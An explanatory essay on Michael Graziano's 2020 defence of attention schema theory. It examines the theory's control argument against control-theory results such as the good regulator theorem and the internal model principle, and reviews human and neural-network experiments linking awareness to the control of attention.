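# Michael Graziano's "Consciousness and the attention schema: why it has to be right" (2020)

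## What the 2020 paper is and what it argues

*Consciousness and the attention schema: why it has to be right* (2020) is a ten-page theoretical paper by Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University. It defends attention schema theory (AST), an explanation of why people believe they have subjective experience. The theory starts from attention, which for Graziano is a physical process in which the brain strengthens some signals over others. The strengthened signals are processed more deeply and have more effect on behaviour. According to AST, the brain also builds a simplified model of this process, the attention schema, and people draw on that model when they say they are aware of something. Awareness here means the subjective experience people report having of a thing, not just the ability to react to it. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) uses "awareness",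 "consciousness" and "subjective experience" interchangeably for this.

*Cognitive Neuropsychology* published the paper online on 20 May 2020 as Graziano's reply to fourteen commentaries on a longer "target article", which he and three colleagues had published there eight months earlier. Some of the commentators agreed with the target article, while others thought AST was wrong or seriously incomplete. Graziano groups the criticism into three recurring worries rather than answering each commentary in turn. The worries are that a bundle of information cannot amount to a feeling, that AST is really a theory of consciousness as illusion and ought to admit it, and that attention is too narrow a base for a theory of consciousness. He answers all three by setting out the theory's logic again, and he reports no new experiments.

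### The theory before 2020

AST goes back to Graziano and Kastner's *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (2011), which proposed that people have brain machinery for working out what others are attending to and apply the same machinery to themselves. In the paper's example, Abel watches Bill look at a coffee cup. Abel's brain cannot represent the competition among signals in Bill's visual system, so it represents something much simpler, that Bill is aware of the cup. Abel comes to believe in his own awareness in the same way.

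The need to control one's own attention, which is important in the 2020 paper, became prominent after the 2011 paper. In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) recalls that the attention schema was originally meant to explain skilled control of attention, not consciousness. That is hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper's abstract, which already offers the idea as a possible explanation of consciousness and puts social perception first.

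The target article, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, had a conciliatory aim. It argued that several supposedly rival theories describe parts of one mechanism, and it began by splitting the word "consciousness" in two:

- i-consciousness (i for information) is the physical process that the brain really has: it selects some information by attention and broadcasts it widely.
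- m-consciousness (m for mysterious) is the intangible inner essence that people say accompanies the information.

On this account, m-consciousness is the brain's rough picture of i-consciousness. In his reply, Graziano compares this to living for years in a house with a picture of that house on the wall and never noticing what the picture shows.

The distinction between i-consciousness and m-consciousness shows how each of the other theories fits with AST. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that systems for speech, memory, movement and decision can all use it. Graziano and colleagues think this explains i-consciousness well, but not why people claim to have a subjective experience on top of the information. Higher-order thought theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that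 state. AST joins the two theories by proposing that the brain has a workspace and a higher-order representation of that workspace. This representation describes how the workspace behaves and what it does, while other models represent its current contents. Illusionism holds that subjective experience, as people ordinarily conceive it, only seems to exist. This fits with AST, in which m-consciousness does not exist as people describe it.

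To show that all of this could be engineered, the target article imagines a machine made of three neural networks. Network A receives visual signals, which compete until a few of them dominate. Network B predicts how A's attention will behave and helps to regulate it. Network C turns the output of A and B into speech. The machine would report the objects in front of it and also claim to have subjective experiences of them, because B's simplified information describes attention as subjective experience. Graziano and colleagues say bluntly that the machine experiences nothing, and also that this is the kind of architecture they propose for AST. Much of the resistance to the theory comes from the combination of these two claims.

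### From having something to saying so

The 2020 reply depends on the difference between having a thing and thinking that one has it. Graziano separates four stages. Something is "really" present if it physically exists. A person "intuits" it, in a deliberately narrow sense, if the brain has built an automatic model of it. A person "thinks" it when higher cognition, such as working memory, has taken up information from that model, and "says" it when the information reaches the machinery of speech. Graziano then applies these stages to four examples.

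Graziano begins with the arm, which he studied for many years. The brain has a body schema, an automatic and simplified model of the body, and the arm schema is the part that represents an arm. The arm schema is an internal model, the technical term for information inside a system that represents something and helps to predict or control it. It covers the arm's shape and inertia, the ways its joints can bend, and what a given command to the muscles will do. It leaves out where the muscles attach, the shape of the bones and the proteins that make muscle contract, because the brain doesn't need these details. Enough of the information in the schema reaches thought and speech that a person with closed eyes can report that their arm is in the air.

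In Graziano's arm example, each step loses information, so the model is less detailed than the arm, the thought less detailed than the model, and the words less detailed still. People don't choose to build the arm schema or learn it from their culture. The schema can be wrong, as when someone who has lost an arm still feels a phantom one. Graziano would reserve the word "illusion" for such mismatches. A working arm schema is also a simplification, but it represents a real arm and is useful.

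Blood flow in the brain is a contrasting case. Its pattern is intricate and constantly changing, but as far as anyone knows the brain builds no model of it, or at least none accessible to thought. People learn about this blood flow from books and scanners, never by introspection. So the presence of something in the brain is not enough to make a person believe in it or talk about it. Graziano needs this point to argue against the most natural explanation of why people say they are conscious, which is that they simply are.

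The same pathway serves for objects outside the body, such as a hamburger. The visual system builds a model of the burger, rich in colour and texture. If the person attends to the burger, the model's signal becomes stronger, and information from it can then reach thought and speech.

The last example is attention, which is as physically real as the arm because it consists of interactions among billions of neurons. If the brain models attention, people should be able to intuit it, think about it and talk about it schematically, as they do with their arms. According to AST, they do so all the time, using the word "awareness".

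The attention schema describes what attention is doing, and Graziano warns that a common mistake is to take it for a second description of the hamburger. The visual model already supplies the burger's colour and shape. The attention schema describes whether the burger caught the person's attention or the person directed it there, how narrow and intense that attention is, how fast it moves, whether a distraction is drawing some of it away, and how it is likely to affect memory, decisions and movement. A person with only the visual model could report a brown, round object, but would need information from both models to claim to have an experience of it.

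### The argument in steps

Graziano does not number the premises, but the reasoning comes apart into three steps and a conclusion.

1. Information step. A person can think or claim something only if the brain contains information describing it. Someone may insist that there is an apple on the table when there is none, to use an illustration from Graziano's 2022 paper, but not without information in the brain that depicts an apple. Claims of awareness work in the same way. People make them because their brains contain information that describes them as aware, and this would hold even if they had a real inner consciousness as well. Since the brain's models are always simplified, the description is simplified too.
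2. Control step. A system that has to control something should have a model of it. The brain controls its own attention, so it should have a model of attention.
3. Identification step. A model of attention should track attention closely but sometimes come apart from it, as the arm schema does from the arm. People should be able to think and speak about its contents, and what they describe should resemble attention with the physical detail removed. Awareness fits on every count, so what people call awareness is what the attention schema describes.
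4. Conclusion. People intuit, think and say that they have subjective experience because their brains have an attention schema, and because thought and speech have access to it.

The identification step depends heavily on the resemblance between attention and awareness, which the target article spells out. Both have a target, belong to an agent, select a little of the available information, and come in degrees. Both extend over the same range of things, from sights and sounds to emotions and memories. Both also affect what a person decides and does, and imply that the mind is dealing with something in depth. Graziano and colleagues argue that a description of attention that kept these features but left out the neurons and competing signals would describe a power to take hold of things with no visible means of doing so. That is close to how people describe consciousness. The other support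 for this step is experimental evidence that awareness usually goes where attention goes.

Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, use AST as a worked example of theory-building and divide its reasoning at a similar point. In their reading, the first step uses a link between awareness and the control of attention to motivate an internal model. The second step is to propose that the information in this model also underlies awareness and people's reports of it. Their version starts from an experimental association, whereas Graziano's control step starts from a principle of engineering. In both versions, showing that the brain models its attention is a separate task from showing that awareness is what the model describes.

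### How strongly Graziano asserts each part

The strength of the paper's wording varies a good deal, although the subtitle suggests a single proof. The strongest phrase, "necessarily correct", appears in the information step, where it describes the claim that the consciousness people think they have is simpler and more schematic than the consciousness they actually have. That claim doesn't mention attention, so one could accept it and still suppose that the simplified model represents some other brain process.

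Graziano makes this separation himself in later papers. His 2022 paper presents a general framework in which the brain contains a physical process, "process A", and an inaccurate model of it. He says there is "no wiggle room" in this framework, and treats AST as one theory within it, in which process A is attention. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), he sets out six hypotheses about what the underlying item might be, one of which is attention.

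In the main exposition of the 2020 paper, Graziano gives the control step a single paragraph and words it cautiously, saying that the brain "should, in theory," use an attention schema to control attention. He is firmer near the end, where he discusses other animals and says that any creature able to direct its own attention must have some kind of attention schema.

Graziano is confident about the identification step but doesn't claim that it must be right. He writes that there is "very little wiggle room" and appeals to the saying that if something walks and quacks like a duck, it is a duck. He also calls the link between the model of attention and claims of consciousness the theory's central hypothesis. In the introduction, he concedes that the paper's title is provocative and promises to argue for the more modest claim that an attention schema is "likely to be a crucial part" of the larger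 system people call consciousness.

### What the theory leaves to other models

The modest version fits the role Graziano gives the schema. In the sentence "I am aware of X", the attention schema supplies the information behind "am aware of". A model of the self supplies the "I", and other models supply X, which could be a hamburger, a bird's song, a sum or a feeling of happiness. Graziano and Webb made the same division in 2015, when they described a larger representation that combines information about the self, attention and the stimulus.

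These cases have almost no content in common, but the person claims to experience each of them. Graziano coins the word "experienceness" for this shared element, which AST is meant to explain. The theory does not cover what makes pain different from the sight of a burger, or how people remember, decide or feel emotion. Graziano compares it to an account of a car engine that concentrates on the spark plugs without denying that the rest of the engine matters. He agrees that the brain must model many other things about itself and that researchers should study those models too. But he argues that without the attention schema, people would have no notion of subjective experience and no way to attribute it to themselves.

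## Theory: does controlling attention require a model of it?

The control step in Graziano's argument rests on a principle about controllers that gets stronger with each statement. In the target article, Graziano and colleagues write that a controller "works better if it incorporates an internal model". Their example is a self-driving car whose controller contains information about how the car moves. In the 2020 reply, Graziano writes that one "should give the system a model", and by the section on animals he has replaced "should" with "must".

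If attention cannot be controlled without a model of it, then seeing an animal direct its attention is enough to show that it has an attention schema. But if a model only improves control, brains may or may not have evolved one, and only experiments can show whether they did.

### Graziano and Dennett on animals

Mammals and birds can direct their attention endogenously, meaning according to their own goals and not just towards whatever is most striking. Graziano writes that this implies "an effective controller, which implies a control model". He compares the attention schema to the body schema. Just as an animal without a body schema would flail about, one without an attention schema would be at the mercy of every new stimulus. He guesses that most mammals and birds have a version that does much the same job as the human one and contains some of the same information. Such animals would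 "know" intuitively that they have subjective experience, though they might be unable to reflect on it.

Graziano presents this as a disagreement with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who he says suggested that only humans, and not dogs, need an attention schema. The opening of Dennett's commentary, *On track to a standard model* (2020), makes a somewhat different point. Dennett says dogs have attention systems similar in many ways to those of people. He thinks they lack the belief in m-consciousness, the mysterious inner essence, because they never learn to compare notes with other dogs about what is going on in their brains. Since dogs don't theorize, they can't suffer from what he calls the theorists' illusion.

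Dennett does connect this with control in a later passage, which the education writer Stephen Downes quotes. He argues that people are not born knowing how to talk about their experiences or direct their attention to them. They acquire these talents through a partly social process, and the resulting brain machinery also helps them control their attention "in myriad ways". On this view, some of people's control over their attention comes from culture.

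Graziano replies by distinguishing two levels of model. Humans have layers of belief and myth about the mind that other animals presumably lack, but he thinks many of these beliefs elaborate a deeper, automatic model of attention that people share with many animals. This is a reasonable answer to Dennett's point about the illusion, since a dog could have the deeper model without the beliefs, but it assumes that the deeper model exists. The studies Graziano cites here show that mammals and birds control their attention well. He infers that they have a model of attention from the principle that a controller must have a model of what it controls. His case for animals therefore depends on whether control theory shows that such a model is necessary.

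### The good regulator theorem

Graziano and colleagues cite three works to support their principle. One is a textbook on model predictive control, a method in which the controller uses a model to calculate the effects of possible actions before choosing one. The method is good evidence that models are useful, but it doesn't show that control is impossible without them. The other two contain mathematical results about whether control requires a model.

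The older result is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system whose state S varies and a regulator that responds with an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. At an airport, S might cover the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, R the events in the control tower, and Z everything that may happen as a result. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

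H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator can therefore score perfectly by producing the same bad outcome every time, such as keeping someone's attention on a mosquito all day. Conant and Ashby also describe a more intuitive criterion, keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, but they don't use it in the proof.

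The proof first supposes that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. The regulator could then lower the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. A regulator that has minimized the entropy can't be improved this way, so all the actions it might take in a given state must lead to the same outcome.

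The regulator might still choose among those actions at random. To make it simpler, Conant and Ashby keep one action for each state and discard the rest, which leaves the outcomes unchanged. This gives a mapping h from states of the system to actions of the regulator, R = h(S). They call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". A table that pairs each state with a response would qualify, and so would a regulator that always does the same thing. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* shows this with the example of a golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees, on a green that slopes so that every putt ends up in the hole. The golfer's regulation is perfect, and the angle is a function of where the hole is, since a constant is a function of anything, but the angle contains no information about the hole.

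The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models of what they regulate, but set these aside as "unnecessarily complex". Thobani points out that a regulator without randomness may be harder to build than one with some noise in it, so the simplest regulator in the theorem's sense may not necessarily be the simplest to design, or presumably to evolve. The theorem also applies only to optimal regulators. Human attention wanders constantly, which suggests that its control is merely adequate, and the proof doesn't establish how a merely adequate controller works.

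### The internal model principle

The control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham developed the other result, the internal model principle, in the mid-1970s. The target article cites their 1976 paper. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, had given a version for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, later gave a more general version that needs only sets and functions. It divides the world into the controller, the "plant" (the thing under control) and the "exosystem", an outside source of signals to which the controller has to respond. It makes four assumptions:

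- Stability: wherever the controller and the plant start, they end up in a pattern that the outside signals determine.
- Perfect regulation: the error, meaning the gap between the target and what the plant actually does, falls to exactly zero.
- Error feedback: the outside signals affect the controller only by way of the error, so while the error is zero the controller runs on its own.
- Detectability: the controller's states over time contain enough information to identify the state of the outside source.

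It follows that the controller contains a faithful copy of the dynamics of the outside source. Once the error is zero, the controller gets no more information from outside, but the signals continue and it has to keep responding correctly. It can only do so by generating the right pattern itself. Wonham also derives both error feedback and the internal model from the assumption that regulation stays perfect when the details of the system vary.

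A small example with made-up numbers illustrates how little such a model need contain. Suppose attention to a task should stay at 0.8, while a distractor drains 0.1 of it at every step. A simple controller adds back half of the error each time:

next attention = attention − 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − attention)

Starting from 0.8, attention falls to 0.7, then 0.65, then 0.625, and settles at 0.6, where the error is 0.2 and half of that offsets the drain. The controller can't remove the error completely, because it acts only when there is one. Adding back the whole error would hold attention closer to the target, at 0.7, but adding back twice the error would make attention swing up and down without settling.

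The controller can also keep a stored term that starts at zero, grows by 0.1 times the error at each step, and is part of every correction. With this term, attention dips to about 0.64 and then climbs back to 0.8, and the stored term settles at 0.1, the same as the drain. If the drain doubles, the stored term moves to 0.2 and attention returns to 0.8, whereas without the term attention would settle at 0.4. Engineers call this component an integrator, and Wonham gives it as a familiar example of an internal model.

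The stored number models only a constant drain. If the drain grew by 0.01 at every step, attention would stay at 0.7, and the controller would need another stored quantity for the rate of growth. The number describes almost nothing about attention, since it corresponds to at most one of the things that Graziano's attention schema is supposed to track, namely the amount of attention that a distraction is drawing away.

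The example also shows a mismatch between the principle and Graziano's use of it. He refers to a model of "the thing to be controlled", which here is attention. But Francis and Wonham prove that the controller needs a model of the reference and disturbance signals, meaning the targets it has to follow and the disturbances it has to resist. In the example, the signal to be modelled is the distractor's pull. Attention is the plant, and the principle does not require a model of the plant.

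The principle also does not apply where regulation is imperfect. The controller without the stored term has no internal model in Wonham's sense, but it still holds attention at 0.6 against a distractor that would otherwise reduce it to zero. If 0.6 is enough for an animal's purposes, the animal has endogenous control without the model, which is a direct problem for the claim that animals "must" have one.

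### Criticisms and repairs

Thobani lists the target article among works in neuroscience and psychology that cite one or both of these results, and argues that neither result can support the necessity of internal models, because both define "model" too loosely. Most of the paper is about the internal model principle, because its definition is the stricter of the two. Thobani's counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The length of the spring corresponds exactly to the height of the ground, and with suitable definitions the spring satisfies all four assumptions and counts as a model of the terrain. But the spring contains information about the ground only while the ground is pressing on it, so it can't be run separately to predict the terrain ahead.

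One could respond by requiring that the outside world not influence the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The rock emits radiation in a regular sequence, which serves as a clock. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, so its resting place shows which kind of wave came first. Grouped in the right way, the rock's states match every later wave, so the rock meets the definition without further contact with the waves. It is still not a model of them in any useful sense, since nothing uses it to predict them.

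Thobani proposes that a genuine model must supply predictions that a controller or a person uses to succeed at a task. Perhaps it must also be able to run, at least for a while, without input from the thing it represents. The integrator comes closer to this standard than the spring, because the controller uses the stored number and the number keeps its value while the error is zero. But the number predicts only that the drain will stay as it is.

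The researcher John Wentworth, who had criticised Conant and Ashby's proof in a 2021 blog post, also proposed a repair. In his version, the regulator receives some information about the system and compresses it into a stored summary. It later receives a second piece of information, which determines its task, and must act using only the summary and this second piece. Wentworth assumes that the possible tasks are so varied that every difference in what the regulator could have inferred about the system matters in at least one of them. He also assumes that the summary contains no more information than the best possible performance requires. Under these assumptions, the summary must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states, given the first information.

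That is a much more substantial model, and the conditions are arguably closer to the brain's situation. A brain can't foresee everything it will need to do with its attention, so it would benefit from keeping general information about that attention. The repaired theorem still assumes optimal performance, though, and doesn't specify how the regulator encodes the probabilities.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a critical online response to Wentworth, argues that a controller only needs information about how good the results of its possible policies would be. In model-free reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error which actions give good results, without representing how its environment works. In a reply, someone who appears to be Wentworth fully accepts this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" accepts it for the repaired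 one.

A more recent theorem does not assume optimality. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start by noting that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting points, it and its environment stay within a set of good states indefinitely. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environmental states that the agent "believes" possible, and these beliefs change in a logically consistent way as the agent acts and receives input.

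The theorem covers every good regulator because it permits trivial models. A doorstop has a single internal state, so its one "belief" about the door never changes, while a detective ruling out suspects changes beliefs with each clue. Both satisfy the theorem, and Virgo and colleagues expect many interesting systems to lie between these extremes. They also stress that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. A defender of Graziano's strong claim could use this theorem to argue that every animal with good control of its attention has a model of some kind, but that model might be as trivial as the doorstop's.

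### The engineering case for a predictive model

The target article's weaker claim, that a controller works better with a model, is much easier to defend, because attention is hard to control. Graziano notes that it has many more degrees of freedom than an arm, since it can spread or narrow, move through space, settle on a colour or a shape, or turn inwards to a memory. It also changes quickly, and because signals in the brain take time to travel, any controller there acts on slightly old information.

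Even in the simple example, adding back half the error would no longer work if the controller received each reading of the error three steps late. It would keep correcting errors that had already changed, and attention would swing more and more widely. Adding back only a fifth of the error would be stable, but attention would sink to 0.3. The controller could do better by recording its last three corrections and combining them with the drain and the old reading to calculate the current level of attention. Attention would then settle at 0.6, as it did without the delay. Otto Smith's predictive control scheme, which Wonham mentions as an early use of an internal model, relies on the same idea.

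This model is closer to what Graziano needs than the integrator was, because it predicts how attention itself will respond to the controller's commands. Graziano and colleagues add that models help a controller adapt. When prism glasses shift the apparent position of a target, or a slight force pushes the arm off course, people miss at first but reach accurately again within a few trials. The standard explanation is that the brain has updated its model of the arm. If the demands on attention change as often as those on the arm, a model of attention would bring a similar benefit. These points make an attention schema a sensible hypothesis, but they do not rule out that the brain uses cruder methods and controls attention less well.

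Even a brain with a good predictive model might not have the kind of attention schema that AST requires. Graziano describes the schema as a distinct set of information that the brain builds about attention, but a controller's model need not be a separate part. Conant and Ashby allow that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". In that case, the model could consist only of the way the controller's connections turn signals into corrections. A researcher might reconstruct a description of attention from those connections even if the brain never uses one.

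The results in control theory also don't require the model to be available to thought and speech. They relate a controller to the thing it controls, and neither the integrator nor the predictive controller needs an output to anything else. Graziano's argument, however, depends on people being able to report what their model of attention contains. The comparison with the arm supports this only in part. Graziano and colleagues note that people can put some components of the arm model into words while others remain implicit, so a model can be essential for control and still be partly inaccessible to introspection.

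## Experiments on people and on artificial neural networks

Control theory doesn't settle whether the brain has an attention schema, so the case for one depends on experiments. If awareness is a model of attention, it should usually track attention but sometimes fail to. AST also predicts that people control their attention less well when they are unaware of what they are attending to, because the brain has not registered where some of its attention has gone.

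### What would count for and against the theory

Good evidence supports the prediction that awareness tracks attention. In experiments on inattentional blindness, people miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. For example, viewers counting the passes in a ball game often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. The loss of awareness can also be partial. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* found that people doing a harder letter task needed clearer pictures to perceive the gist of a scene.

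Many experiments also show attention without awareness. Graziano and colleagues point out that researchers can usually produce this only with faint or masked stimuli at the edge of detection. In 2019 they knew of no clear evidence for awareness without attention.

Such evidence would count against AST, because awareness would then have no attention to describe, but how strongly is less clear. In the 2020 reply, Graziano argues that a few mismatches don't refute the theory, any more than a phantom limb refutes the arm schema. He says the theory needs awareness to track attention "with relatively little slippage", but he doesn't say how much slippage would be too much. He also argues that people who notice something at the edge of their vision have probably given it some covert attention (attention that moves without the eyes). That is plausible, but he is inferring attention from awareness.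 A real test needs a separate measure of attention, such as reaction times.

The prediction about control is a better test of AST, because rival views also expect attention to sometimes occur without awareness. If the two were independent, people would often have one without the other. If awareness were just strong attention, weak attention would occur without it. Neither view predicts that attention becomes harder to control when awareness is missing. Graziano and Webb derived that prediction from AST in 2015, and it would be strong evidence against the theory if people controlled their attention just as well without awareness.

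### Distractors too faint to notice

In a 2006 study of control, Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe asked participants to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. The researchers varied the share of dots that moved in the same direction. Thorat and Chopra report in their September 2026 review that performance fell sharply when 5% of the dots moved together but recovered as the share rose, even though one would expect stronger motion to be more distracting. At 20%, the motion did not detectably impair performance.

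In a separate test, people could not tell the dots' direction at 5% coherent motion. In an earlier study from the same group, with a closely matched display, people did not report detecting any coherent motion at that level. When Tsushima and colleagues lowered the contrast of the dots, people needed more coherent motion to see its direction. The level that distracted them most also rose, which suggests that it depended on how visible the motion was rather than on a fixed amount of motion.

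Graziano and colleagues think this fits AST very well. If people are unaware of the motion, their model of attention has a gap, and the brain can't reduce attention that it hasn't registered. They add that the result counts against treating awareness as an especially strong form of attention, since people paid less attention to the dots when they were aware of the motion.

Tsushima and colleagues had a simpler explanation, based on brain scans. At around 5%, activity was highest in a visual area that responds to motion and stayed low in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which they thought was suppressing the distraction. With stronger motion, prefrontal activity rose and activity in the motion area fell. They proposed that a weak signal can disturb the task without being strong enough to trigger suppression. This explanation requires a threshold for suppression, but not necessarily a model of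 attention.

### Attention to seen and unseen cues

In 2016, Webb, Kean and Graziano, in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, tested the theory more directly. A white spot appeared for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right of the centre of a screen, and rings then appeared on both sides as a mask. When the rings followed immediately, people reported seeing the spot on 30% of trials. When the rings came 50 milliseconds later, the figure was 80%. A tilted target then appeared on one side, and people pressed a key to show which way it leaned. If the spot had drawn their attention, they should respond faster to a target on the same side. The measure of attention was therefore a difference in average reaction times:

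Δt = time when the target is on the other side − time when it is on the same side

In one experiment, 75 people also had to say at the end of each trial whether they had seen the spot, which gave them a reason to attend to it. The target appeared between 165 and 590 milliseconds after the spot. When the timing of the mask let people see the spot, attention to it stayed roughly level over this period. When the mask hid the spot, attention varied significantly. Average attention did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and at 270 milliseconds the hidden spot drew more attention than the visible one.

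Another 75 people did the same task but were not asked about the spot, so the spot was irrelevant to the task. Attention to a visible spot now fell, and by 485 milliseconds people were briefly avoiding its location, an automatic effect called inhibition of return. Attention to a hidden spot faded to zero, but people did not go on to avoid its location.

When people could see the spot, they kept attending to it if it mattered and suppressed attention to it if it didn't. When they couldn't see it, its relevance made no significant difference to their attention at any interval. We would expect this result if people control attention poorly without awareness.

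However, the evidence for instability is weaker than it sounds. Webb and colleagues tested each person at only one of the five intervals to keep the sessions short. The "fluctuations" are therefore differences between groups of 15 people, not observed changes in any one person's attention. Variation over time also need not mean instability, because attention could rise once and then fade.

Another experiment with 26 people used a barely visible dot at two levels of contrast and measured attention 50 milliseconds after it appeared. Higher contrast increased attention considerably when people were certain they had missed the dot, but only a little when they were certain they had seen it. Webb and colleagues had predicted this too, reasoning that outside forces more easily disturb a system without a model. The critical interactions in the three experiments were statistically significant, but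 only modestly, with p-values of .02, .02 and .03.

People who see a cue can decide how much attention to give it, so awareness might help control attention in that trivial way. Webb and colleagues accept that this might explain the result on stability, but they think it is unlikely to explain the other two, because inhibition of return is usually automatic and 50 milliseconds is probably too short for a decision.

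### The weaker-signal alternative

A more serious possibility is that a stimulus people fail to see leaves a weaker signal in the brain, and that the weak signal causes both the lack of awareness and the poor control. Webb and colleagues reply that a weaker signal should have drawn less attention, which is not what they found. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but a signal cut short by the mask could also have a different course over time.

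The result with the dot has a similar alternative explanation. A dot's pull on attention might level off once its signal is strong enough, so extra contrast would matter mainly for dots that people miss. But then seen dots should also draw more attention overall than missed ones, and Webb and colleagues found no significant difference.

Thorat and Chopra looked for studies that could rule out a weaker signal as the explanation, either by matching how well people performed on a direct test of the stimulus or by finding a pattern that a difference in signal strength alone can't explain. Their best case for attentional control is Tsushima and colleagues' study, because the weaker signal was more disruptive. They give less weight to several others, including a 1997 study by McCormick in which people knew that a target usually appeared opposite a cue. People responded faster on the opposite side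 when they saw the cue, but faster on the cue's own side when they missed it. This looks like a failure of control without awareness, but McCormick did not check whether people had equally good information about the cue in both cases.

The best-matched comparison in the review concerns a different ability, judging one's own perception. Persaud and colleagues (2011) studied GY, a man with damage to the visual cortex who can discriminate things in part of his visual field while reporting almost no awareness of them. They adjusted the stimuli until he was about equally accurate in his normal field (76%) and his blind field (79%). He reported seeing the stimuli on 43% of trials in the normal field and 3% in the blind field. When he could bet on his answers, the correlation between his bets and his accuracy was .52 in the normal field and .30 in the blind field. This result, from one patient,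 suggests that awareness goes with better judgement of one's own perception even when performance is equal. It is not obvious why AST would predict this. Thorat and Chopra suggest that the brain may have a more general system for modelling its own processes, of which a model of attention could be one part.

Even a good control for signal strength doesn't show that awareness controls attention. Thorat and Chopra note that a stronger signal might both trigger a control process and produce awareness. The two would then occur together without either causing the other.

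Matching attention is also difficult. *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016) compared brain activity with and without awareness of a stimulus that drew a similar amount of attention in both conditions. Morales and colleagues objected that the match was imperfect. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), Graziano replied that researchers can roughly equate the level of attention, but agreed that attention behaves differently without awareness. AST predicts that difference, which would make an exact match hard to achieve.

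Other theories also predict a link between awareness and control. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, a review of research on cognitive control, notes that a leading version of global workspace theory connects the two directly, and describes their relationship as "highly debated". Some evidence suggests that control doesn't require awareness. *A Cue from the Unconscious* reported that masked symbols can lead people to anticipate where something will appear. Earlier studies had used masked arrows, which may direct attention by reflex. If people can deliberately direct their attention with cues they never see, AST would have to explain why they didn't need awareness to do so. One possible answer is that people can control attention without awareness, but less precisely. Only a direct comparison of seen and unseen cues could test this.

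In the target article, Graziano and colleagues describe the studies by Tsushima and Webb and say that the findings "do not prove AST" and that many other explanations may be possible. They argue that AST at least makes simple sense of a complicated pattern. The human studies give reasonable support to a link between awareness and the control of attention, but that link could exist even if awareness were not the model that controls attention.

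### An artificial agent that loses track of its attention

Researchers can't remove a person's attention schema to see what happens, but they can build artificial networks with and without one. Such simulations can show whether a model of attention is useful, or even necessary, for a particular task, but they can't establish that the model is awareness. None of the networks described here makes claims about its own experience.

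In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent on a simple game. A ball, shown as one black pixel, falls down a small grid, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. At every step, random black pixels fill much of the grid, making the ball hard to find. The agent also moves an "attention" window, a small square with no noise inside it. In one version, the agent had a built-in schema, a second display that always showed where the window was. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) reports that the schema was essential for learning to control attention. But because Wilterson and Graziano had supplied the schema, their study couldn't show whether a learning system would develop one itself.

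Piefke and colleagues therefore changed the second display. It now contained a square that the agent could move separately from the window, and nothing forced the agent to use it to track attention. The agent gained points for keeping the ball in the window and for catching it, and lost points for failing. With half of the pixels turned black at random, the average scores were:

| Agent | Tracking the ball (maximum 4) | Catching the ball (maximum 2) |
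|---|---|---|
| Learned to use the movable square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Had a built-in copy of the window's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Learned to use the square, which then moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to track its attention, and did as well as an agent with a built-in schema. The square didn't copy the window's movements exactly, but it gave partial information about the window's position that the agent could combine with what it saw. A separate network could work out the window's position 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone, and 81% from the picture and the square together.

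The schema helped most at intermediate noise levels. When noise filled the whole grid, the window was the only clear patch, so the input showed where the agent's attention was and the agent hardly needed a schema. A model of attention was therefore necessary only when the input didn't show the state of the agent's attention.

It is an open question whether brains are in that position. Piefke and colleagues point out that attention in the brain suppresses signals outside its focus, which might make it easier to infer where attention is. Conspicuous distractions might make it harder again. Their agent's task was also made easier because the square was the same size as the window and could make the same three moves. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, and having one might have reduced its need for a schema.

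### Agents that work together

AST began as a theory of how people understand each other's attention, and Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested this social side in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*. They used the kind of attention found in transformers, the networks behind modern chatbots. This attention calculates how much weight to give each part of the input. They built several versions. In the one based on AST, a second network learned to predict the result of attention and could switch parts of attention off. In the others, the second network came before attention, after it or alongside it, or was left out.

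Teams of agents had to avoid ghosts in one game and clean a maze in another. The AST version scored best, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. The games measured how well the teams did, not whether the agents were predicting each other's attention.

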